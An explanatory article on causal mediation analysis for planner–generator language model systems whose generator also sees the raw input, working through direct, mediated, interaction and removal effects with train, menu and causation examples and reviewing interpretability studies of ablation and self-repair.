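# Direct and Plan-Mediated Effects When a Language Module Also Sees the Raw Input

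## What is a planner–generator system with a bypass?

A planner–generator system has two modules. The planner reads the input, such as a question, and produces a plan. The generator, a language model, uses the plan to write the final output. In some systems the generator also receives the original input, so the input can affect the output by changing the plan or by reaching the generator directly. Any route by which the input reaches the generator without passing through the plan is a bypass.

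A bypass can limit what people learn from a plan. *Planner and Executor* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2025), which pairs two language models in this way, says an advantage of written plans is that a person can check the intermediate steps. Checking the steps helps a person assess the answer only if the answer depended on them. With a bypass, the generator may have solved the problem from the input, and it might have written the same answer whatever the plan contained. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method that splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Applied to these systems, it can show how much the output depends on the plan.

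### The two modules

Papers use several names for the generator. Berrayana and colleagues call it an executor, meaning the language model that produces the final answer from the question and the planner's output, without further explicit reasoning. Their planner is a language model whose output supports the solution but does not give the final answer.

A plan can be text, which the system adds to the generator's prompt, or vectors, which are lists of numbers from the planner's internal state. Researchers call the second kind a latent plan. Two different models rarely share an internal format, so a latent plan may need translation. In the system of Berrayana and colleagues, a small trained network called the projector converts the planner's vectors into a form that the generator accepts as input.

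Given the question "A train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours; how far does it go?", the planner produces the plan "60 × 3 = 180", and the generator writes "The train travels 180 km." If someone changes the speed to 80 km/h, the planner produces "80 × 3 = 240", and the generator writes "The train travels 240 km."

This plan already contains the answer, but a plan doesn't have to. If the plan were "Multiply the speed by the time", the generator would have to find the 60 and the 3 in the question and do the arithmetic. With "60 × 3 = 180", it only has to word the answer. The complete plan is the harder case because the question and the plan each contain enough information to produce the right answer. On a strict reading of the executor's role, the planner should stop before it reaches the answer, but this is difficult to enforce with latent plans. Berrayana and colleagues cite evidence that some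 language models encode the correct answer internally before they write it out.

### The causal graph

The system can be drawn as a graph of three variables: the input X, the plan P and the output Y. An arrow runs from X to P, because the planner computes the plan from the input, and another runs from P to Y. If the generator also uses the input, a third arrow runs from X to Y, which turns the graph from a chain into a triangle.

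A structural causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call these rules mechanisms, and they leave probability out of their definitions because they have deterministic neural networks in mind. The planner–generator system needs two mechanisms:

P = f(X)

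Y = g(X, P)

Here f is the planner and g is the generator. Many generators sample words from a probability distribution, but the equations still hold if Y is a probability, such as the probability that the generator writes "180". Without a bypass, the second equation becomes Y = g(P).

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes PLaT, a system without a bypass. Its generator writes each short stretch of text from the current latent vectors and the words it has already written in that stretch, without receiving the question. Berrayana and colleagues' system has a bypass. A diffusion language model, which fills in the words of a text in parallel over repeated passes, makes the plan, and an autoregressive model, which writes one word at a time, receives both the plan and the question.

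Which design a system has depends on everything that enters the generator. The question may arrive as text in the prompt or as stored internal states from an earlier pass over the question. PLaT's planner keeps such states while it works, but the generator has no access to them. A plan that copies the question word for word does not create a bypass, because the copied question still travels through the plan, and the graph does not specify how much a plan may carry.

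The plan is a mediator, a variable on a path between a cause and its effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to parts of neural networks, from single neurons up to the output of a whole layer. A plan is a coarse mediator by that standard, since it may consist of dozens of words or thousands of numbers. An experiment that treats it as one variable can show that the plan matters, but not which part of it does. The word "bypass" fits the usage in statistics, where *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes direct effects as those that "bypass the mediator".

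*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a medical example with the same triangular structure. A drug causes headaches as a side effect, and patients who get them take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through the aspirin. The drug corresponds to the input, the aspirin to the plan and the recovery to the output. A doctor who knows only that treated patients recover more often cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the drug's direct effect.

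Two modules can have an open connection without an arrow between them in the graph. Under the definition of Geiger and colleagues, one variable has an arrow to another if, for at least one setting of all the remaining variables, changing the first changes the second. If a generator receives the question but its output never depends on it, the bypass is open but there is no direct arrow. There is a direct arrow if the generator takes only the words "train" and "km" from the question, even if every number comes from the plan. We therefore learn very little from the presence of the arrow, and it is more useful to ask which part of the output depends directly on the question.

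### Interventions and ablations

In ordinary use, the input and the plan change together. The 60 km/h question always comes with a plan that ends in 180, and the 80 km/h question with a plan that ends in 240. An observer could not tell, even from thousands of such runs, whether the generator had relied on the input or the plan.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. It is usually written with Pearl's do-operator, where do(P = p) means "set the plan to p". This replaces the mechanism f with a constant, so the plan no longer depends on the input. For example, an experimenter can leave the 60 km/h question in place and apply do(P = "80 × 3 = 240"). The generator then computes its output from a question about one speed and a plan for another, which never happens in normal operation.

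Such experiments are far easier on a neural network than on a patient. Pearl notes that some comparisons between the direct and indirect routes would require observing the same person both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. With a language model, the experimenter can run the same model under both conditions, saving the plan from one run and inserting it into another while keeping the weights and every other setting the same.

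Holding the plan fixed closes the route through the plan and leaves the direct route open. An experimenter can't close the direct route this way, because it is a single arrow with no variable along it to hold fixed. Pearl's remedy is to change how the cause reaches the effect. In his hiring example, a law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender; if they have no other sign of it, gender can influence their decision only through the applicant's qualifications. A planner–generator system permits a similar step because the planner and generator each get their own copy of the input. The experimenter can give the planner the 80 km/h question and leave the generator with the 60 km/h question.

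An ablation is an intervention that removes the information a component carries so that researchers can see what the system does without it. Geiger and colleagues compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region suggests that the region contributed to that ability. The simplest way to ablate a written plan is to delete the text. The choice is less obvious for a latent plan. Researchers may replace activations, the numbers inside a network, with zeros, an average over many inputs, values from a different input, or a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's performance. They may also add random noise.

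The choice can affect the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a network and not necessarily a neutral one. If a generator fails when its latent plan is replaced with zeros, it may have lost information it needed, or it may have received an input unlike anything in its training data. An empty plan gives the generator no guidance about the train, whereas a plan for a different question, such as "80 × 3 = 240", gives it guidance that contradicts the question.

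### Why designers leave the bypass open

The most basic reason is that plans leave things out. The plan "60 × 3 = 180" includes no train, distance or unit, so a generator given only this plan could not determine whether to write about kilometres or the price of sixty boxes. The question might also have included the passenger's name or a request for a reply in French. A planner could copy all of this into the plan, but the plan would then approach the length of the question and lose much of its purpose.

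A bypass also gives the generator a chance to correct a bad plan. Suppose the planner writes "60 × 3 = 150". A generator that has the question can notice the mistake and write 180, while one that has only the plan may notice the faulty multiplication but cannot check whether 60 and 3 were the right numbers. This protection is attractive when the planner writes poor text. *Latent-DARM* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 work, pairs a diffusion planner with an autoregressive generator on the grounds that diffusion models plan well but write less fluent text, while autoregressive models write fluently but have more trouble revising a plan as a whole. Its generator receives both the question and the plan.

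The generator may not make the correction even when it can see the question. In their 2025 experiments, Berrayana and colleagues suspected that disfluent plans were misleading the generator. In one pairing, it answered 27.0% of the hardest mathematics questions correctly with a written plan, compared with 36.5% without a plan.

A bypass is also convenient. An off-the-shelf language model already accepts a question as its prompt, so a designer can append a written plan to the question without changing the architecture. Removing the question takes more work because the generator then has to learn to write from plans alone. PLaT, for instance, trains its planner and generator together so that the generator can reconstruct text from latent vectors.

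Designers want the bypass to supply details such as names and units, but it sends the generator the whole problem. The question that contains the word "train" also contains 60 km/h and 3 hours, so a generator that can multiply can find the answer from the question alone. Nothing in the architecture restricts it to using only those details.

### What the generator might be doing

The generator in such a system may work out the answer from the input and give the plan little or no weight. It may instead take the answer from the plan and only put it into words, using the question for the unit and phrasing. Or it may be able to do both, following the plan when there is one and solving the problem itself when there is not. On the original train question, all of these generators write "The train travels 180 km", so that sentence doesn't show which kind of generator wrote it.

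Changing the plan can reveal how the generator reaches its answer. Given the 60 km/h question with the plan "80 × 3 = 240", a generator that solves the problem itself writes 180, and one that only words the plan writes 240. A generator that can do both could write either, so its answer shows which source prevails when the two conflict, but not what it would write with only one. If the experimenter deletes the plan, a correct answer of 180 shows that the generator can solve the problem alone, but not that it does so when a plan is available.

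The answer may also vary from question to question within a single system. Berrayana and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, as one of the generators in their 2025 experiments. Without a plan, it scored 87.5% on ARC-Easy, which contains simpler science exam questions, and 3.5% on problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. Such a generator rarely needs a plan to answer the science questions correctly, but it can almost never solve the competition problems by itself, so a correct output on those would usually have to draw on the plan.

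## How are the effects through the plan and around it defined and measured?

Causal mediation analysis compares the generator's results on matching and mismatched pairs of questions and plans. Two questions and their plans make four pairs, so the generator is run four times. Every main effect defined here is a difference between the results of those runs.

### The four runs

In the train example, the old question uses 60 km/h and the new question uses 80 km/h. The experimenter measures one outcome in every run, here the probability that the generator answers 240, and writes it as f(input, plan). From here on, f stands for this outcome, not the planner.

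The two digits after the f identify the run. The first is for the question the generator sees, and the second is for the question the planner saw when it made the plan. A 0 means the old question and a 1 means the new one, so in f10 the generator sees the new question and a plan made from the old one. The probabilities in this table are hypothetical.

| | Old plan ("60 × 3 = 180") | New plan ("80 × 3 = 240") |
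|---|---|---|
| Old question (60 km/h) | f00 = 0.02 | f01 = 0.60 |
| New question (80 km/h) | f10 = 0.30 | f11 = 0.96 |

The runs f00 and f11 occur in ordinary use. The other two are plan swaps, which give the generator one question and the plan for another. The four runs take two planner calls and four generator calls, all with the same settings.

If the answer always appears at a known position in the output, the experimenter can read its probability from the model. Otherwise they can sample many outputs and count how many give 240 as the answer. Sampling adds error, and the error is largest for quantities that combine all four runs. With 100 outputs per run, the interaction of 0.08 in this example would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish it from zero.

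The target answer has to stay the same in all four runs. Accuracy, the usual score for these systems, doesn't work as the outcome because the correct answer changes with the question. If a system answered both questions correctly, the total effect on accuracy would be zero even though every output changed from 180 to 240. Repeating the calculation with 180 as the target also helps, because the generator fails to answer 240 in 70% of cases in the f10 run, and f10 alone doesn't show whether it followed the old plan to 180 or produced some other number.

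### The effects

| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | f11 − f00 | 0.94 |
| Direct effect | f10 − f00 | 0.28 |
| Mediated effect | f01 − f00 | 0.58 |
| Interaction | f11 − f10 − f01 + f00 | 0.08 |
| Removal effect | f11 − f10 | 0.66 |

The total effect is the change in the output when a user changes the speed in the question. For the direct effect, the generator gets the new question but keeps the old plan, so any change in the output must have come through the bypass. For the mediated effect, the generator keeps the old question and gets the new plan, so any change must have come through the plan.

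These two effects add up to 0.86, which is 0.08 short of the total. The difference is the interaction, and its formula follows from subtracting the direct and mediated effects from the total:

(f11 − f00) − (f10 − f00) − (f01 − f00) = f11 − f10 − f01 + f00

An interaction means that the plan's effect depends on which question the generator is given. The new plan raises the probability of 240 by 0.58 when the generator gets the old question and by 0.66 when it gets the new one. The new question raises it by 0.28 with the old plan and by 0.36 with the new plan.

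The removal effect starts from the ordinary run on the new question and replaces its plan with a baseline, here the old plan. It equals the mediated effect plus the interaction:

(f01 − f00) + (f11 − f10 − f01 + f00) = f11 − f10

In numbers, 0.58 + 0.08 = 0.66. A removal test therefore can't isolate the mediated effect. When the plan and the question can each produce the answer alone, the interaction is negative and may cancel most of the mediated effect.

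In a system with no bypass, the generator's question makes no difference, so f10 = f00 and f01 = f11. The direct effect and the interaction are then zero, and the mediated effect, removal effect and total effect are all equal. If a generator ignores its plan, f01 = f00 and f10 = f11, so the total effect is entirely direct.

### Choices that change the numbers

The removal effect depends on what replaces the plan. If the experimenter blanked the plan instead of using the old one, and the generator then answered 240 with probability 0.70, the removal effect would be 0.96 − 0.70 = 0.26 instead of 0.66. Blanking the plan takes a fifth run, because the other four don't determine its result. The identity above holds only if the removal effect, the mediated effect and the interaction all use the same baseline plan.

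The mediated effect also depends on the direction of the change. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the mediated effect of the reverse change. For the change from 80 km/h back to 60 km/h, the generator starts with the new question and the new plan, and then gets the old plan. The mediated effect of this reverse change is f10 − f11 = −0.66, so the total effect of the original change is 0.28 − (−0.66) = 0.94. The removal effect is the mediated effect of the reverse change with its sign flipped. Testing the same pair of questions in opposite directions gives mediated effects of 0.58 and −0.66, which differ in size because of the interaction.

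Even the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. Researchers often convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. On that scale, the four runs in the example give a total effect of 7.07, a direct effect of 3.04 and a mediated effect of 4.30, so the interaction becomes −0.27. A positive interaction in probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the generator combines the plan and the question in any special way. It may only reflect where the four values fall between 0 and 1.

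### Where the definitions come from

The definitions come from epidemiology, where researchers wanted to know how much of an exposure's effect on disease ran through some intermediate condition. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that the most common method at the time can give a biased estimate of the direct effect. That method adjusts for the intermediate variable, for example by comparing exposed and unexposed people who had the same value of it.

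The same mistake is possible with a planner–generator system. Suppose an analyst has only logs of ordinary use and compares runs that happened to have the same plan. An 80 km/h question will have the plan "60 × 3 = 180" only if the planner made an error, perhaps because the question was badly worded. Bad wording can also confuse the generator, so the analyst might attribute to the bypass a difference that the wording caused. In the four-run experiment, the wording stays the same and only the speed and the plan vary.

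Pearl published general definitions in 2001 that also cover nonlinear systems. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that Pearl gave the name "natural" to what Robins and Greenland had called the "pure" direct effect. The direct effect here is Pearl's natural direct effect, and the mediated effect is his natural indirect effect. In a linear system the two always add up to the total effect, because the reverse change has an equal and opposite effect. Neural networks aren't linear, so the two may not add up to the total.

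VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, later gave the interaction its own term by showing that what researchers often take as the indirect effect splits into a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interactive effect. In the train example, 0.66 splits into 0.58 and 0.08. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes the mediated interaction as a combination of four outcomes with the same form as f11 − f10 − f01 + f00.

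In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made what they call a first attempt to interpret language models using causal mediation analysis. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model, and treated its internal parts as mediators. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1.

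To measure a neuron's direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it would have had for "man". These correspond to f10 and f01, with the neuron in place of the plan. They divided each change by the original ratio, so their total effect for this prompt was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. This division doesn't alter the relative sizes of the effects for one prompt, but prompts with a small original ratio can dominate an average over many prompts.

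For attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects approximately added up to the total. This surprised them because the model is nonlinear. They derived the condition for an exact sum, which is that the removal effect equals the mediated effect (f11 − f10 = f01 − f00 in the notation used here). This condition held approximately for their heads and bias measure, but that is no reason to expect it to hold for a plan and a generator.

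When they intervened on the neurons of the small GPT-2 model one at a time and added up the indirect effects, the sum was 4.0, but intervening on all of them at once gave an indirect effect of 112.3. An experimenter who swaps a plan word by word and adds up the changes could similarly underestimate the effect of the whole plan.

### Natural and controlled direct effects

The direct effect in the table is natural in Pearl's sense because the plan keeps the value that the planner gave it for the old question. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the plan at a value p that the experimenter chooses:

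controlled direct effect at p = f(new question, p) − f(old question, p)

The controlled direct effect can vary with the choice of p. It is 0.28 with the old plan, the same as the natural direct effect, and 0.36 with the new plan. With a blank plan, suppose again that the generator answers 240 with probability 0.70 on the new question and 0.02 on the old one. The controlled direct effect is then 0.68. The generator can often answer 240 on the new question without a plan, but the old plan makes that answer less likely.

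Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the treatment does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor gives the patient aspirin both with and without the treatment. Both results are correct because the natural effect concerns the patient's actual habits, while the controlled effect concerns a policy on aspirin.

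Measuring the natural effect across a set of questions means keeping the plan that the planner wrote for each old question. Measuring a controlled effect might mean using the same blank plan for every question, or the same general instruction, such as "Multiply the speed by the time." The natural effect is better for measuring how much of an observed change in the output bypassed the plan, while the controlled effect with a blank plan is better for measuring what the generator can do alone.

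*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a version by VanderWeele that adds a fourth term by splitting the natural direct effect into a controlled direct effect and a "reference interaction". The reference interaction is the change in the input's direct effect when the mediator goes from the chosen reference value to its natural one. In the example, with a blank plan as the reference, the controlled direct effect is 0.68 and the reference interaction is 0.28 − 0.68 = −0.40. The reference interaction is negative because the old plan suppresses an answer that the generator could otherwise have reached from the new question. If the old plan is the reference, this term is zero and the sum has three terms again.

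### Why natural effects usually need an untestable assumption

A patient's f10 is the outcome of taking the drug with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. No one can observe a patient both with and without the drug at once. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each patient goes through both conditions in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. One such assumption is that the exposure and the intermediate variable never interact to cause disease.

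A hypothetical drug can cure half of all patients, but only if they also take aspirin. Without the drug, half of the patients take aspirin, but nobody recovers. The drug gives everyone a headache, so they all take aspirin. The missing information is whether the patients who would take aspirin without the drug are the ones it can cure.

If they are exactly the same people, the average of f10 is 0.5. It is 0 if they are exactly the other half, and 0.25 if the two traits are unrelated. In all three cases, a trial that randomizes only the drug would show that half of the treated patients recover and none of the untreated ones do. A trial that randomizes both the drug and aspirin would also give the same result in all three cases, with half of the patients given both treatments recovering and nobody else. The natural direct effect could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5, and neither trial can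 narrow that range.

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that the traits are unrelated, at least among patients who share certain measured characteristics. In Pearl's formal version, a patient's outcome at a given drug and aspirin level must be independent of how much aspirin they would have taken under the other treatment. Statisticians call this a cross-world independence assumption because it relates outcomes from situations that can't both happen. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that a randomized trial could not detect such a dependence. Naimi (2014) lists the need for such assumptions among the issues that make natural effects hard to interpret. Estimating controlled direct effects doesn't require these assumptions, because a trial can randomize both the drug and the aspirin.

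### What separate modules make possible

An experimenter who can call the planner and the generator separately can measure f10 directly, without a cross-world assumption. Vig and colleagues note that language models in general offer this advantage, because researchers can observe the output for the same sentence under any intervention.

This works only if the generator has no other source of information about the input. If it also reuses memory from the planner's pass over the question, f10 could refer to more than one run, and the experimenter has to choose which question that memory comes from.

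If the planner samples its plans, one plan per question isn't enough. The experimenter has to draw many plans for each question, run the generator on them and average the results. The planner's random draws must also be independent of the generator's. Pearl's formulas for this case, with Pr(p | question) for the probability that the planner writes plan p, are:

direct effect = Σ Pr(p | old question) × [f(new question, p) − f(old question, p)]

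mediated effect = Σ [Pr(p | new question) − Pr(p | old question)] × f(old question, p)

Both sums run over all possible plans, so the direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the planner writes each plan for the old question.

Suppose the planner writes "80 × 3 = 240" for the new question nine times in ten, and "80 × 3 = 210" otherwise. With the old question and the faulty plan, the generator answers 240 with probability 0.02. The average value of f01 is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.542, and the mediated effect falls from 0.58 to 0.522 even though the generator hasn't changed. A small mediated effect can therefore come from an unreliable planner as well as from a generator that makes little use of plans. An experimenter can study the generator alone by fixing one pair of plans and reporting the effect for that pair.

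The four runs are also hard to interpret because a mismatch between the question and the plan may change how the generator works. A generator that normally copies the number from its plan might respond to the conflict between 60 km/h and "80 × 3" by doing the arithmetic itself. The value of f01 would still be correct for that run, but it would understate how much the generator relies on the plan in ordinary use.

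### Why "percentage mediated" is ambiguous

Researchers often want to report a single percentage for how much of an effect runs through the mediator. In the train example, the mediated effect divided by the total effect is 0.58/0.94, or 62%. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for medical researchers, adds the mediated interaction to the pure indirect effect before dividing by the total. This sum is the removal effect, so the percentage becomes 0.66/0.94, or 70%.

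Another approach is to divide by the sum of the separate effects, which here would give 0.58/0.86, or 67%. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* warns about this type of calculation because the sum need not equal the total effect. All three percentages come from the same four runs, and they agree only when the interaction is zero.

The total effect can differ greatly from the sum of the direct and indirect effects. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two work against a disease only in combination. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, but the total effect is not.

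A plan that names only an operation can behave in the same way. Let the old question be the 60 km/h one, with the plan "Multiply the two numbers." The new question is "A train covers 240 km in 3 hours; how fast does it go?", with the plan "Divide the first number by the second." The target answer is 80, and the generator always does what the plan says with the numbers in its question:

- f00: 60 × 3 = 180, so the probability of answering 80 is 0.
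- f10: 240 × 3 = 720, so it is 0.
- f01: 60 ÷ 3 = 20, so it is 0.
- f11: 240 ÷ 3 = 80, so it is 1.

The generator needed both the numbers from the question and the operation from the plan, so the direct and mediated effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the total effect. The percentage mediated is 0% if the interaction doesn't count as mediated and 100% if it does, and neither figure shows that both inputs were needed.

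The percentage mediated also depends on how it is averaged over questions. Suppose one pair of questions has a total effect of 0.9, all of it mediated, and another has a total effect of 0.1, none of it mediated. The average of the two percentages is 50%, but the average mediated effect divided by the average total effect is 0.45/0.50, or 90%. Percentages also become unstable when the total effect is close to zero, and they can exceed 100% when the direct effect is negative. An experimenter can avoid these problems by reporting the average of each of the four runs and how much each varies between questions.

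## Why can removing a plan change nothing even when the generator follows it?

Removing a plan shows only what the generator does without it. If the generator can reach the same answer from the raw input, removing the plan changes nothing, even if the plan fully determined the output when it was present.

### A warning with two triggers

A restaurant uses a planner–generator system to write its menu. The planner turns each recipe into a short plan. The generator writes the menu entry from the plan and the recipe, and adds an allergy warning if either mentions nuts. The old recipe is for plain rice, and the new one is for rice with cashews. Each plan mentions nuts only if its recipe does. The outcome is 1 if the entry has a warning and 0 otherwise.

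The old recipe with the old plan produces no warning, so f00 = 0. In the other three runs, the recipe, the plan or both mention nuts, so f10, f01 and f11 are all 1. The direct effect is 1 because the new recipe triggers the warning even with the old plan, and the mediated effect is 1 because the new plan triggers it even with the old recipe. The total effect is also 1, so the interaction is −1. If the new recipe stays in place, replacing the new plan with the old one changes nothing because the generator still sees the cashews in the recipe, so the removal effect is 0.

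Suppose the restaurant gets complaints about needless warnings and changes the rule so that the generator warns only if both the plan and the recipe mention nuts. Now f11 is the only run with a warning.

| Effect | Warns if either mentions nuts | Warns only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Direct | 1 | 0 |
| Mediated | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |
| Removal | 0 | 1 |

The generator uses the plan under each rule. An experimenter who measures only the removal effect will miss this under the "either" rule, and one who measures only the mediated effect will miss it under the "both" rule.

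The same problem affects the search for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) borrow the terms OR gate and AND gate from electronics for the two patterns, and compare two kinds of experiment. "Noising" corrupts one signal in a normal run, and "denoising" restores one signal in a corrupted run. They show that noising finds every connection in an AND gate but not in an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Removing a plan is a form of noising, and measuring the mediated effect is a form of denoising.

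They also looked for these gates in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They labelled a connection OR if only denoising found it and AND if only noising did, and then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. This suggests that a trained language model contains both patterns, although the check is not fully independent because the labels came from similar interventions.

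The OR connections nearly always came from components with the same function, and the AND connections from components with different functions. Similarly, a complete plan such as "60 × 3 = 180" serves the same function as the question, whereas a plan that names only an operation has to be combined with the question.

### Three generators on 100 problems

Three systems work on the same 100 problems with the same planner. Its plans imply the right answer on 90 of them. Each generator can also solve 90 from the input alone. They differ in how they use the plan:

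- Generator A follows the plan and works from the input only if the plan is blank.
- Generator B ignores the plan.
- Generator C consults the plan only on the 10 problems that it can't solve, and the plan is right on 9 of those.

An experimenter runs each system with its plans intact, with blank plans, and with plans swapped between problems. Each swapped plan implies a wrong answer to its new problem.

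| Generator | Correct, intact | Correct, blanked | Correct, swapped | Answers that follow the swapped plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 99 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Generators A and B both still score 90 when their plans are blanked, so blanking doesn't distinguish A, which always follows the plan, from B, which never does. Swapping the plans separates them completely. Generator C loses 9 answers when its plans are blanked, so its plan looks more important than A's, although C uses the plan on only a tenth as many problems.

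Accuracy alone would also not distinguish B from C in the swap experiment. Both get 90 right with swapped plans, because the 10 problems on which C follows the wrong plan are ones it would have failed anyway. To find those 10, the experimenter has to check whether each wrong answer follows from the swapped plan.

Comparing answers one by one also helps when plans are blanked. The planner is right on 9 of the 10 problems that the generators can't solve and on 81 of the 90 that they can. When A's plans are blank, A loses the 9 answers that only the planner had right and gains the 9 that only the generator can work out. Its score stays at 90, but 18 answers change between right and wrong. B's answers don't change. This comparison would show that A uses its plan, but it would badly understate how often, since A followed the plan on all 100 problems.

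Some benchmarks leave little room for a removal effect. Berrayana and colleagues' small Llama generator scored 87.5% on ARC-Easy without a plan, so even if it had copied every answer from perfect plans, removing them would have lowered its score by only 12.5 points.

A swap can also fail to reveal that a generator uses its plan, because the generator may notice the mismatch and solve the problem itself, producing results like B's. Answers that follow the swapped plan are strong evidence that the generator can use plans. If the answers don't follow it, the experimenter should try a subtler change, such as putting "60 × 3 = 190" in the original plan instead of substituting a plan about another train.

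### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and lawyers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. On the counterfactual view of causation, an event causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The legal version is the "but-for" test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has largely assumed this view, and that its experiments therefore systematically miss redundant causes.

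In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken it, the outcome is overdetermined, meaning it has two sufficient causes and doesn't depend on either one alone. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. This is preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it otherwise. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock.

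Generator A is a case of preemption, since it doesn't use its own ability to solve the problem when it has a plan to follow. The allergy generator could be a case of either. It might read both sources every time, or it might read the recipe only if the plan doesn't mention nuts. Both versions give the same results in the four runs, so the effects can't distinguish them. An extra run could, by pairing the cashew recipe with a plan that includes "contains no nuts". Only the version that reads both sources every time would still print the warning.

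Mueller classifies the known cases of backup behaviour in language models as preemption. He writes that simple ablation would find the preempting cause and miss only the backup. That holds if the backup is weaker than the cause it replaces, because the output then gets somewhat worse when that cause is removed. Generator A's backup is as accurate as its plan, so an ablation test based on its score would miss both the plan and the backup.

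The conclusion then depends on which input the experimenter removes first. If they blank A's plan first, accuracy doesn't fall, and they may discard the plan as irrelevant. Removing the question as well then destroys A's performance, so the question looks essential. If they remove the question first, they reach the opposite conclusion, because A can still follow its plan. Chen and colleagues describe the same outcome in automated circuit searches, which can keep a single connection from an OR gate and drop the rest.

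Mueller recommends inserting a signal where it is absent as well as ablating it where it is present, and sometimes ablating several components together. For a plan, inserting the signal means giving the generator the old question with the new plan. He concedes that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also concedes that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has some measurable influence. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported don't settle whether simultaneous overdetermination occurs, because a backup produces the same pattern as two causes acting at once.

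Removing a plan can mislead even when the plan and the raw input are only partly redundant. Suppose the allergy generator prints its warning with probability 0.90 if only one of them mentions nuts and 0.95 if both do. The mediated effect is 0.90, but the removal effect is 0.05. Many experimenters would set a threshold above 0.05 and report that the plan doesn't matter.

The but-for test also depends on which alternatives the tester considers. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) gives the example of Bob, who dies after Jane gives him half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, she is a cause under the test, because Bob would have survived. If her only alternative was half a dose, the two halves would still have killed him, and neither woman is a cause under the test.

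Whether an answer depends on the plan also varies with the alternatives considered. Most of generator A's correct answers don't depend on the plan if the only alternative is a blank plan, but all of them do if misleading plans also count as alternatives.

Definitions of causation disagree about Dyrkolbotn's example. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's early definitions but not under Halpern's later one. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that contributes to the outcome as a cause, which would include Jane. Experimenters studying a language model can avoid much of this dispute by reporting whether and how each replacement plan changed the output.

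### Self-repair inside language models

The best-known evidence of backup behaviour in language models comes from experiments on their internal layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured the logit of the model's top choice for the next word. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.

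They measured each layer's importance by how much its own output added to the score, and by how far the score fell when they replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts. They call the second measure a total effect, but it corresponds to the removal effect of a plan. They expected it to be at least as large as the first, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

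Later layers were making up for the loss. In one example, when researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late layers that normally push the top word's score down also pushed less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that had added 1.0 to the score would appear from the ablation to have added only about 0.3.

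McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant. Other researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, explained the weak effect, but McGrath and colleagues rule this out because the model they studied was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several model families compensated when individual attention heads, which are much smaller than layers, were ablated. They used ordinary text from the training data. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head.

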